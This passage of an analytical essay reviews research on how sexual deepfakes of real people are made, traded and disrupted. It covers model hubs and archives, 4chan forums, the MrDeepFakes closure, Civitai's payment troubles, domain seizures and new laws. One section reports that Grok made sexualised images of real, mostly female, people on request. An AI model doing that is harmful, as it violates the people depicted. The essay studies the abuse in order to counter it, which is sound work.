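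Researchers could fill some of the gaps without uploading a photograph or paying an operator. They could check a fixed list of sites every day and record when a host, sign-in button or payment option disappears and when a substitute appears. ISD's automated survey collected much of this information, but only once, in March 2026. The share of customers who pay by card is harder to observe from outside and would have to come from payment companies, a court case or leaked accounts.

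## Applying the method where little is sold: free models, forums and public chatbots

A nudification website can lose its card payments, its adverts or its place in an app store. Someone who makes images at home with a free model has no customers and pays no supplier, so a defender has to find out what else that person depends on. It may be a hub that stores files, a forum whose members give advice, or a company whose chatbot makes the images.

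### What people get instead of money

In the formula for an operator's loss, *R* + *vt*, *v* is what the operator earns per day. For an unpaid maker, *v* is some satisfaction other than money. Financial records don't show it, but a defender can still ask what it depends on.

In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) studied MrDeepFakes, then the leading website for sexual deepfakes, which closed in May 2025. They report that people make sexual deepfakes for sexual gratification, to harass and humiliate the person shown, or to exert power over a partner.

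Removing images from websites has little effect on someone who makes them for private use. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs other pupils to see the picture, so a platform that blocks it takes away much of the reason for making it. But someone who wants power over a partner may only need to show her the picture and threaten to send it to others.

*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) examines the methods and motives of people who make sexual content with AI. It includes first-hand accounts from people who had made images of others without consent, and Medeiros and colleagues cite it as evidence that the motives vary widely. First-hand accounts can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. The paper's subject is also broader than abuse, since AI sexual content need not depict a real person.

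Some members of MrDeepFakes did buy and sell sexual deepfakes, and they could pay for custom ones. The site's rules limited targets to well-known celebrities, but Han and colleagues found little enforcement. Disrupting payments could have hurt the sellers, but not the members who made images for themselves or gave them away.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* describes a similar mixture on 4chan. Some people who fulfil requests for free seem to want recognition, while others use the free images to advertise paid work on private platforms. If demand for the paid work fell away, the advertisers would have less reason to post, but the people seeking recognition would continue.

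### Free files and the trade around them

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai, a large model hub. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 times each. Of more than 2,000 models they examined closely, 96 per cent targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers.

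Downloads are a poor measure of abuse because someone who downloads a file may never use it or may make thousands of images with it. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that many people may keep their models to themselves or share them privately, where researchers cannot count them.

When a hub removes a file, people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. The removal stops people who look for the file later only if they can't find another copy. If someone finds one after ten minutes of searching, the removal has delayed them by ten minutes.

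*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs for image models that developers advertised for purposes the hubs prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947 such models, counting versions and copies separately. The hubs had copied about 41 per cent of these from elsewhere. One archive listed 8,318 of the models, including 997 no longer available on the hub they came from.

4chan users rely on archives even more heavily. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 1,451 explicitly sexual models among those that users had linked to, and 864 of them were LoRAs of particular people. A single archive supplied nearly all the sexual models, and the original hubs had deleted 63 per cent of those at least once. This share is much higher than the 12 per cent that Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because forum users go to an archive mainly for files they cannot get elsewhere.

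The files in an archive may be easy to move, even if the archive looks like a chokepoint because so many people use it. The archive that Wang and colleagues examined is mainly a catalogue of links. They traced 3,820 of its files to 942 collections that 424 accounts had uploaded to a mainstream hub. The hub could delete those files without the archive's cooperation. However, it relies heavily on user reports, and few people would notice what the collections contained because four-fifths of them had no description or an empty one.

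Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so that each hub can recognise files another has banned. This takes little effort and suits mirrored files because they are normally exact copies.

Wang and colleagues classified only 935 of the models, about 4 per cent, as imitating real people, so much less of their study concerns SNCII than its total suggests. Three-quarters of all the models were for sexual content and more than a third for copyrighted characters, with many in both groups. The difference between 935 and the earlier 35,000 does not measure a decline. Wang and colleagues collected their data later, and counted only models that turned up in keyword searches and openly advertised a prohibited use.

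The same caution applies to the evidence about money. About 5,400 of the models linked to outside websites, and 43 per cent of the links led to sites where customers pay creators. The largest connected group, of 668 models, shared a price list and a record of 914 completed commissions, but it dealt mainly in pornography and copyrighted characters.

Two companies also let customers run 3,930 of the models online without downloading them. The ordinary method works well here because each company decides which models it offers and can see who pays, but neither discloses how much customers use the models.

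Some trade does involve depictions of real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the rewards that Civitai users offered for custom work. Of 321 requests for deepfakes, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. Only 24 openly asked for sexual content, but this probably understates the risk, because a model of someone's face can be used for more than one purpose. Ending the rewards would remove one reason to make such models, but it wouldn't stop people from making them for their own use.

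### Sorting 282,154 forum posts

Forums supply advice as well as files. To find out who provides it, Medeiros and colleagues classified every post made between June and November 2025 in a recurring 4chan thread about SNCII. The table lists the main roles. A post could have more than one role, so the numbers overlap.

| Role | What the post does | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Socialiser | Chats, reposts or reacts | 241,653 |
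| Creator | Shares generated images or answers requests for them | 80,856 |
| Veteran | Comes from a named user or discusses the community's history | 22,568 |
| Requester | Asks for an image, a file or advice | 9,780 |
| Teacher | Shares files or instructions, or answers questions about them | 3,659 |

Two researchers first labelled 400 posts by hand, choosing ones with a lot of discussion of tools. Their agreement score before they settled their differences was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. They then trained software to recognise roles and actions, and used keywords to find mentions of tools and files.

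They tested the result on 200 other posts using the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the software's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 80 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent give an F1 of about 0.69. The software's F1 was 0.92 for resources, 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions, such as asking for or sharing an image.

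These averages are weak evidence of how well the software recognises rare labels. Teaching posts made up 1.3 per cent of the total, so a random sample of 200 would contain two or three, too few for a reliable test.

Medeiros and colleagues say that most of the errors were missed labels, which would make their counts lower bounds. But the software labelled 17,702 posts as requests for images and only 9,780 as coming from requesters of any kind, so it either missed the requester label on thousands of posts or wrongly labelled thousands of posts as requests.

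The broad pattern is more reliable. Three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that let people make images independently. The nudification model mentioned most often in the thread came up 1,049 times there but only 18 times in the Reddit communities where people promoted paid apps. The two groups seem to get their tools from largely separate sources, so closing a paid service would probably have little effect on the people in this thread.

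### Whether teachers are a chokepoint

Medeiros and colleagues propose disrupting the teachers. Their main evidence comes from the 391 people who posted under a name. Of these, 172 shared generated images, and 71 of those had first appeared in another role. Forty of the 71 (56 per cent) had interacted with a teacher before sharing their first image.

This apparently strong connection leaves out the 219 named users who never shared an image. If 56 per cent of them had also dealt with a teacher, contact with a teacher would not help predict who became a creator. Medeiros and colleagues do not give that figure, so the table shows how the result would change under three assumptions.

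| Assumed share of the 219 who had dealt with a teacher | Became creators after contact | Became creators without contact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (44 people) | 40 of 84 (48%) | 31 of 206 (15%) |
| 56% (123 people) | 40 of 163 (25%) | 31 of 127 (24%) |
| 80% (175 people) | 40 of 215 (19%) | 31 of 75 (41%) |

Even the first row would not prove that teachers turn people into creators. People who have already decided to make images are more likely to ask for help, and people who post often are more likely to talk to everyone, including teachers. Sixty-six of the 71 began by chatting, but some of them may have known how to make images from the start.

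A better test would compare people who asked for help and got it with those who were ignored. Medeiros and colleagues already have some of the data, since only 55 per cent of the requests for resources got any response. Those who got an answer might have asked better questions, but at least both groups would have wanted to learn.

The named users are also a small and unusual group. They wrote about 4 per cent of the posts, and ten of them wrote two-thirds of that share. About 90 per cent of the teaching posts were anonymous. A named user may also have posted anonymously earlier and learned from a teacher then.

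Teachers may also be easy to replace. Each new thread repeated links to the same written guides, so a newcomer could learn without speaking to anyone, and 31 of the 71 had no recorded contact with a teacher. The guides and links are probably better targets than the teachers. Hosting companies can delete the guides, and forums can remove posts that link to them. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the study came out, but nobody has measured how quickly replacements appeared or whether fewer people learned in the meantime.

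The forum may also be unwilling to act, as users complained that moderators left prohibited threads up for hours. A target fails the last of the four checks that Clayton and colleagues recommend if only an unwilling company can reach it.

### Two boards, two response rates

Medeiros and colleagues give another reason to focus on teachers. Only 62 of the 17,702 requests for images they studied succeeded, and they suggested that disappointed requesters might learn to make their own. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covers a different 4chan board and reports a success rate about 65 times as high.

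| | Medeiros and colleagues | *From Celebrities to Anyone* |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One recurring thread on a general board | A board devoted to requests |
| Period | 165 days in 2025 | 41 days in early 2026 |
| Material | 282,154 posts, text only | 80,366 posts, including images and videos |
| Requests for images | 17,702 | 16,876 |
| What counts as a response | A direct reply that shares media or a resource | A sexual AI image or video of the same person anywhere in the thread |
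| Requests with a response | 62 (0.4%) | 3,814 (22.6%) |

Part of the gap comes from differences between the boards. People use the request board to ask for images or to make them for others. They use the recurring thread more to share finished images and exchange tools. The targets of requests also differed. In the thread, the software labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for private individuals, whereas three-quarters of the requests on the request board were for people who were not celebrities.

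The definitions explain some of the rest. The request-board study used face recognition to match each request with images in the same thread, so it could count an image as a response even if someone had posted it earlier or for another requester. Such mistaken matches should be most common for celebrities, but the response rate was 25.2 per cent for them and 21.7 per cent for everyone else, so accidental matches to celebrities cannot account for most of the responses. The software could also miss a response if the face was unclear.

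The figure of 62 is probably much too low. Of the requests, 7,365 received at least one reply, and 42 per cent of all posts in the threads had an image or video attached. It would be surprising if so few of the replies included one. Medeiros and colleagues also report three successes out of 100 to 200 requests in most months, which does not fit their own totals.

Which target to choose depends on which figure is more accurate. If almost nobody gets an image by asking, removing the people who take requests achieves little, and the supply of tools and advice matters more. If more than a fifth of requests succeed, the people who fulfil them are important suppliers. Applying both definitions to the same board would show how much of the gap between the figures comes from how success is measured.

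The request board also shows who is targeted. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 24,105 items of SNCII, about a third of them videos, and classified 55.8 per cent as showing people who were not celebrities. Anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform counted as a celebrity.

The software that made this distinction was right for 88 of 100 test images. It had instructions to call someone a celebrity only when it was confident, so it probably mistook some lesser-known celebrities for ordinary people. If all the errors were of this kind, the true share of ordinary people would be about 44 per cent, so they may not be the majority, though they would still be a large part of the total.

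*From Celebrities to Anyone* compares its result with the 4.7 per cent found in earlier research and concludes that abuse has shifted towards ordinary people. This is plausible because some newer tools need only one photograph, while training a LoRA takes a collection. But the earlier research studied websites that focused on celebrities, so the comparison mixes change over time with differences between websites.

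Sixty-one named users had each posted at least five items on the board, and together they posted 21 per cent of the total. The top ten posted about 14 per cent, so banning them would leave most of the supply, unless they were also posting anonymously.

A ban could still set back suppliers who want admirers or paying customers. Anyone can post on 4chan without a name, but a name carries the reputation that attracts both, and a banned supplier would need time to build a new reputation.

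Requests peaked when the most prolific supplier opened new threads, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* concludes that such suppliers create demand. That may be true, but a supplier could also choose to post when the board is busy, and people may save their requests until someone is there to answer. Counting requests for several weeks before and after a supplier leaves would help distinguish these explanations.

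### Developers who release models and companies that run them

The developer of an open-weight model fully controls it only until release. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that the choices developers and hubs make predictably shape later misuse. They found that sexual AI videos came disproportionately from a small number of open-weight models, which a few hubs distributed. On the 4chan request board, detection software attributed two-thirds of the videos to a single model and 7 per cent to the next most common.

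This concentration may mean only that users prefer the leading model, not that they depend on it. If its developer had made it less suitable, many might have used the next best one. The developer reported removing inappropriate material from the training data, but people still adapted the model to sexual content. Filtering makes the work harder for the first person to adapt the model, but once that person shares the adapted version, everyone else needs only to download it.

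A company that runs a chatbot keeps control of it after release, because every request passes through the company's computers. Grok's owner also owns X, the platform where users could request and publish images. Publishing a sexual image of a real person used to require finding a tool, giving it a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. Grok's users could do all this in one public exchange.

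Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often Grok made sexualised images of real people at a user's request. They collected about two million public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a researcher reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of those analysed. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the figure to 2.94 per cent.

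The two percentages differ only in how they treat those 57 cases, so the narrow gap between them does not show how precise the estimate is. Nobody reviewed all of the 47,398 conversations that the model did not flag. If it missed one case in 100 of these, there would be about 474 more cases and the share would be 4 per cent. X had restricted the feature in January, so these cases happened despite the restrictions.

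About 81 per cent of the people depicted appeared feminine, and 86 per cent of the conversations involved only one target. Fontana and colleagues also estimated that 23 per cent of the targets were private individuals, but their software assigned the right public role only 52 per cent of the time, so that figure is at best a rough estimate.

The confirmed cases came from 839 users. The nine most active accounted for 20 per cent of cases, and the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56 per cent. X can identify these accounts, whereas 4chan's moderators usually cannot identify anonymous posters. The January restrictions limited making images through Grok's account to paying subscribers, so someone who lost an account would have to pay for another.

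Suspending repeat offenders would not be enough, because the other 44 per cent of cases came from users who appeared only once in the data, and the image was already public by the time anyone could report it. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend checking each image before publication. The check has to consider the photograph, the request and the result together, because a request to change someone's clothes can sound harmless on its own. The company can see all three, while a bank, a model hub or a forum sees at most part of the exchange.

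Such a check would also affect lawful users. If it wrongly refused 2 per cent of the other conversations in the sample, it would block about 970 acceptable images while stopping at most 1,526 abusive ones. The company would have to decide whether that trade-off was reasonable, and it has a financial reason to be lenient because it sells subscriptions that include image-making. A regulator can change that incentive by fining the company, but fining hundreds of anonymous people who share files is much harder.

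Some users would move elsewhere. Ding and colleagues cite reporting that people had used two other leading chatbots to put women in photographs into bikinis. But few companies run chatbots of this quality, and each can change what its chatbot will produce. Users who turned to open-weight models would have to learn how to run them, and not all would bother. Even in the 4chan thread, where people had free models and others willing to teach them, Grok accounted for 13 per cent of mentions of models.

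## What interventions have done to image abuse so far

Companies, prosecutors and legislators have acted against most stages of image abuse, from the hubs that host the models to the websites that publish the images. There is usually a public record of what they announced or removed, but little evidence of how much abuse followed. The main exception is the closure of MrDeepFakes, because researchers compared activity on other sites before and after it.

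### The closure of MrDeepFakes

An earlier ban led to the creation of MrDeepFakes. In February 2018 Reddit closed a deepfakes community with more than 90,000 subscribers, and the new site opened about a week later.

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already indicated he would sign. On 5 May visitors to MrDeepFakes found only a notice. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that the notice gave the loss of a service provider and of data as the reason, and said the site would not relaunch. The technology news site 404 Media could not establish why MrDeepFakes had closed, according to *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*.

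The Act was not yet law, so it cannot have compelled the provider to withdraw. The provider may have acted in anticipation of it or for an unrelated reason. Losing its data may have hurt the site as much as losing service, because an operator with a full copy of its files can take them to another host. The closure shows that a single supplier can bring down a large site by withdrawing, but it does not show which kind of supplier a defender should approach next.

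### Estimating what would have happened without the closure

For 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three other places where people share or request SNCII: 4chan's request board and two explicit websites, which they call A and B. They compared each with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of time series that the events should not have affected.

Suppose a website's deepfake section received 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before an event. Two other sections received 80, 90 and 100 posts and 120, 130 and 140 posts, so their average matches the deepfake section in every week. If the two sections receive 110 and 150 posts in the week after the event, the expected figure for the deepfake section is 130. If it actually receives 160, the estimated effect is 30 extra posts.

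In general, the expected number of posts in a given week is

*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>

where each *x* is the number of posts in a comparison section that week. The weights *w* cannot be negative and add up to 1. The software chooses the weights that best reproduce the deepfake section's activity before the event, then keeps them fixed.

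Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro chose their comparison sections from other sexual material on the same site, so an outage or a change in the site's popularity should affect both sides of the comparison.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation, treating each comparison section in turn as the affected one. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the deepfake section has the highest of the 27 ratios, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

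| Series | Average weekly gap after the events | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, posts in the deepfake section | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged as fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
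| Website B, posts tagged as celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Over the 23 weeks after the events, these gaps add up to about 17,000 extra posts on Website A, 76,000 on 4chan and 2,400 AI-generated posts on Website B. These are roughly 23, 15 and 5 per cent of all posts in those sections during the study.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events redistributed activity rather than suppressing it. The evidence is strongest for Website A. The 4chan analysis had only ten series to compare, so its p-value could not fall below 0.10 and would miss the usual 0.05 threshold however large the rise. The fall in celebrity posts on Website B could be due to chance, or users may have started avoiding the tag.

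### Whether the closure caused the rise

The House vote and the closure came a week apart, so the study estimates their combined effect. If the law deterred some people while the closure sent others to new sites, the estimate would show only the net result.

On Website A, activity began to rise above the expected level in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis as if the event had happened on 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risk of illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. The rise appears with either date, and the average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week. But because the rise began before the closure, the closure cannot have started it. They suggest that users may have anticipated the new laws.

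4chan has a different problem, because an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and it came back only three days before the House vote. The request board then recovered faster than the other adult boards, but some of that difference could reflect how quickly each board's users returned.

The comparison sections may also have been a poor guide to what would have happened without the vote and the closure. A better image or video generator released that spring would have increased posts in the deepfake sections and left most others unchanged, and the method would have attributed the increase to the vote and the closure. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also covers genuine intimate images, and several comparison sections on Website A collect material from paid accounts, some of it possibly shared without consent. If the law deterred those posters, the expected level was too low, which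 made the estimated rise too high. On Website B, the AI-generated tag also covers images of people who do not exist.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not subtract the activity that disappeared with MrDeepFakes, so their results do not give the change in total activity. They cite a count of 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes over its seven years, an average of about 134 a week. The estimated rise on Website A alone is more than five times that. The total number of posts probably did not fall, unless MrDeepFakes had become far busier by 2025 or activity fell sharply on sites outside the study.

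The study counted contributions, not views, so harm may still have fallen. An image on a smaller site may reach fewer people than it would have on the best-known one. On 4chan, 86 per cent of a sample of 1,000 opening posts were requests for SNCII, and people who have lost their usual source may ask more often without receiving more images. The study is good evidence that closing the leading site did not stop growth elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that the site's users moved to these three places.

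### Seizing the domains of image sites

Prosecutors have since begun to close such websites themselves. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized domains that it said were used to publish forged sexual images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized 12 more domains under a court order. Those sites had depicted about 1,200 people, according to the office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026).

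*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the New York case began when one woman complained about finding images of herself. Prosecutors had not charged anyone, and District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites were still running. Bragg thought the companies that host the material would be a good place to start.

The number of people depicted indicates the stakes better than the number of domains, but neither shows what happened to the images afterwards. Seizing a domain removes a site's address but can leave its files untouched. Sellers of online attacks often returned within a day or two of losing their domains. Investigators could check whether image abuse sites do the same by searching regularly for copies of the seized sites and, with the consent of the people depicted, for copies of their images.

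### Civitai's loss of card payments

The clearest case of payment pressure in image abuse involves the model hub Civitai. Civitai (2025) reports that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments.

Civitai first tried a partial concession. In April it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, made material based on real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from that material, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy the processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users on 20 May that card payments would soon stop. The processor withdrew on 22 May, a day early.

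The same day, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image depicting a real person, even innocent ones. The company said it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment firms. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed that week, and the EU's AI Act.

Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, with little success. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* found that such requests continued. The site was supposed to attach a notice to them saying that only non-sexual images were allowed, but the notice was missing from 10 of the 24 requests that openly sought sexual images.

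The requests involved little money. Over 14 months, people paid about $13,800 through the site for all requests for adult material, most of which did not involve real people, although some people also paid privately. Cutting off the people who made the models would therefore have cost them little. Payment processors had influence because the company that hosted the models needed card payments.

Civitai says the number of people buying its on-site currency fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53 per cent. This is some of the best available evidence on what a website loses when it can't take card payments, but the company removed its models of real people in the same week, which may be why some customers left. The figures are for buyers, not revenue, and they come from a company that was complaining about its treatment.

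Civitai kept sexual content and looked for other ways to take payment. In October it restored card payments on a separate site for non-sexual material. On the main site, users could no longer spend free credits on sexual images. The company also announced plans for software that would let anyone run a similar hub without depending on a payment processor. If the plan succeeds, defenders may find it harder to enforce a ban on real-person models, because they will have to persuade many small hubs instead of one large company.

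### What happened to the removed models

404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the removal would make these images significantly harder to produce, at least temporarily. Users had already begun to save the files. Wang and colleagues found a sudden transfer of harmful models from Civitai to the main archive on 24 April, the day after the first new rules. The archive added nearly four-fifths of that month's harmful models that day.

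Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules influenced developers' choice of platform. But other people may have copied many of the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to save models from Civitai that intensified after the May announcement. Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their work, which was considerate to people who had made lawful models but also gave the archivists time to save more.

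The number of new harmful models on Civitai fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts are weak evidence about the effect of the ban on models of real people, because the ban applied only to the last ten days of May and such models were only a small part of the study.

A second hub later temporarily restricted both pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment pressure, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Each such decision leaves fewer convenient places to repost a removed file, so action by several hubs could achieve more than the same action by one.

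Medeiros and colleagues looked for signs of displacement in a 4chan thread, where mentions of models, add-on files and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. They suggest that people who had lost access to Civitai's models were looking for them there. But their data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with the level before the ban. The rise also came about two months after the ban, although users had started saving files before it.

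One post from July suggests that the ban had some effect. The poster could not find models of two particular women and complained that people now had to make new celebrity models privately. A single complaint cannot show how common this was, but it suggests that the archives had not preserved everything. The ban may have delayed some abuse of those two women.

### When a service withdrew its rewards

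Promotion on Reddit fell after one nudification app changed its reward scheme. The provider made this change itself, so the case shows what might happen if defenders could use the much simpler measure of blocking the rewards, not that they have managed to do so.

There may be another explanation. In October 2025, the month of the change, Reddit users complained that they could no longer reach one of the apps through Telegram. If this was the same app, which Medeiros and colleagues do not say, people may have stopped promoting it because it had stopped working. A stronger test would compare several apps that changed their rewards at different times, and count new paying customers as well as posts.

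### Letters to payment companies and removals by app stores

Public officials have also appealed to companies that each supply many services. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to major payment companies urging them to do more against SNCII. Ding and colleagues note that the National Association of Attorneys General also sent a letter to search engines.

Sending a letter takes a defender almost no effort, and payment companies can clearly force a website to change its rules. But the attorneys general asked the companies to look for sites that often hide behind intermediaries. Seven months later, ISD's scan still found unconfirmed traces of well-known payment firms on dozens of nudification sites. A proper test would count the merchant accounts that the companies closed and track sales at the affected sites afterwards.

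The app stores have mostly responded to lists of apps that outsiders gave them. They removed apps after the Tech Transparency Project's investigation, but this does not show that they can find the next disguised app without help.

### Who is liable under the new laws

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image without consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement, and Medeiros and colleagues warn that relying on one agency risks selective enforcement.

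They found that the Act does not cover most of the people in their study. Someone who requests an image, teaches others how to make one or promotes a nudification service is liable under it only if they also publish an image.

The removal duty will work better on some sites than on others. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Website B generally complied with removal requests, while Website A had no formal process for them and appeared to operate through companies linked to Belize. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request, and by then other users may have saved the image. The law may therefore help a woman who finds her picture on Website B but do nothing for one whose picture is on Website A.

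Medeiros and colleagues found forum users who knew about the Act and shared more extreme material in private groups because they believed the law did not cover them. Another user dismissed the Act because people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. These comments are evidence that some users felt safe, but they cannot show that the law deterred nobody, because anyone who stopped posting out of fear would be missing from the data.

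Both studies of forum activity also ended in 2025, before the removal duty began, so neither can show whether the duty works. They cover only the period when the criminal ban was new and few people had seen it enforced.

Britain regulates the websites through its Online Safety Act. The regulator, Ofcom, fined 4chan, which has challenged the enforcement. Britain has also made it an offence to create a sexual image of an adult without consent, even if the creator never publishes it. In December 2025 the British government said it would also ban nudification tools, and the European Union has taken steps towards a similar ban under its AI Act. Both moves came after the forum studies had stopped collecting data.

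For paid services, a ban on tools would fill the largest gap in the American law, because prosecutors could act before anyone complained about a particular image. It would do less about free models that people already have on their computers.

### Objections to payment pressure and wider liability

Payment companies can make platforms remove far more than abusive content. According to Civitai, the processors demanded that it remove all sexual content, rather than improve its checks for consent. Most of the harmful models that Wang and colleagues found were for sexual content, but few openly imitated a real person. A company that removes all sexual content to stop imitations of real people will also remove drawings, fiction and images of invented adults, many of them lawful. Civitai's April rules prohibited fetishes that had nothing to do with real people.

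The people who lose access have little say in the decision. 404 Media described payment processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. A processor can end a contract because it considers a customer too risky, without having to give reasons or hear an appeal as a court would.

The objection applies less strongly to dedicated nudification services, which seem to have few lawful users. For a general model hub, a payment company could instead require the removal of models of real people made without their consent, without restricting other sexual material.

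Even this narrower rule has drawbacks, because Civitai's ban also affects fan art of film characters if the actor is recognisable, and people who want models of themselves. But a hub cannot solve the problem by allowing only models that their creators label as non-sexual, because it cannot control how people use a file after downloading it. Checking the consent of the person depicted would be better, and Civitai says it is working with other companies on standards for this. Until such checks exist, I would accept losing some harmless celebrity models to protect people who never agreed to appear in one.

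Wider criminal liability raises a similar difficulty. Medeiros and colleagues want the law to cover people who request images, teach others or develop the tools, but they caution that an overly broad law could do unintended harm. An explanation of how to train a LoRA is equally useful to an illustrator and to someone who wants to abuse a classmate, so a law that punished the explanation itself would threaten ordinary tutorials. Requiring proof that the teacher knew the purpose would be safer, and this would be easy to show when someone asks how to make sexual images of acquaintances and another user tells them.

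Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro draw a warning from two American laws passed in 2018 that made websites more liable for sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites closed, but within months the number of advertisements had risen and more people were visiting foreign sites outside American jurisdiction. Researchers found no apparent effect on violence against women. Wider liability for image tools could likewise push users towards operators who ignore removal requests.

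The comparison has limits, because people who sell sex may depend on advertising for their income, while many people who make SNCII have no income to protect and may give up if making it becomes inconvenient. Leaving things as they are also restricts expression, and a fair assessment of any restriction has to count that lost speech. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that women who have suffered this abuse withdraw from online life for fear of more harassment.
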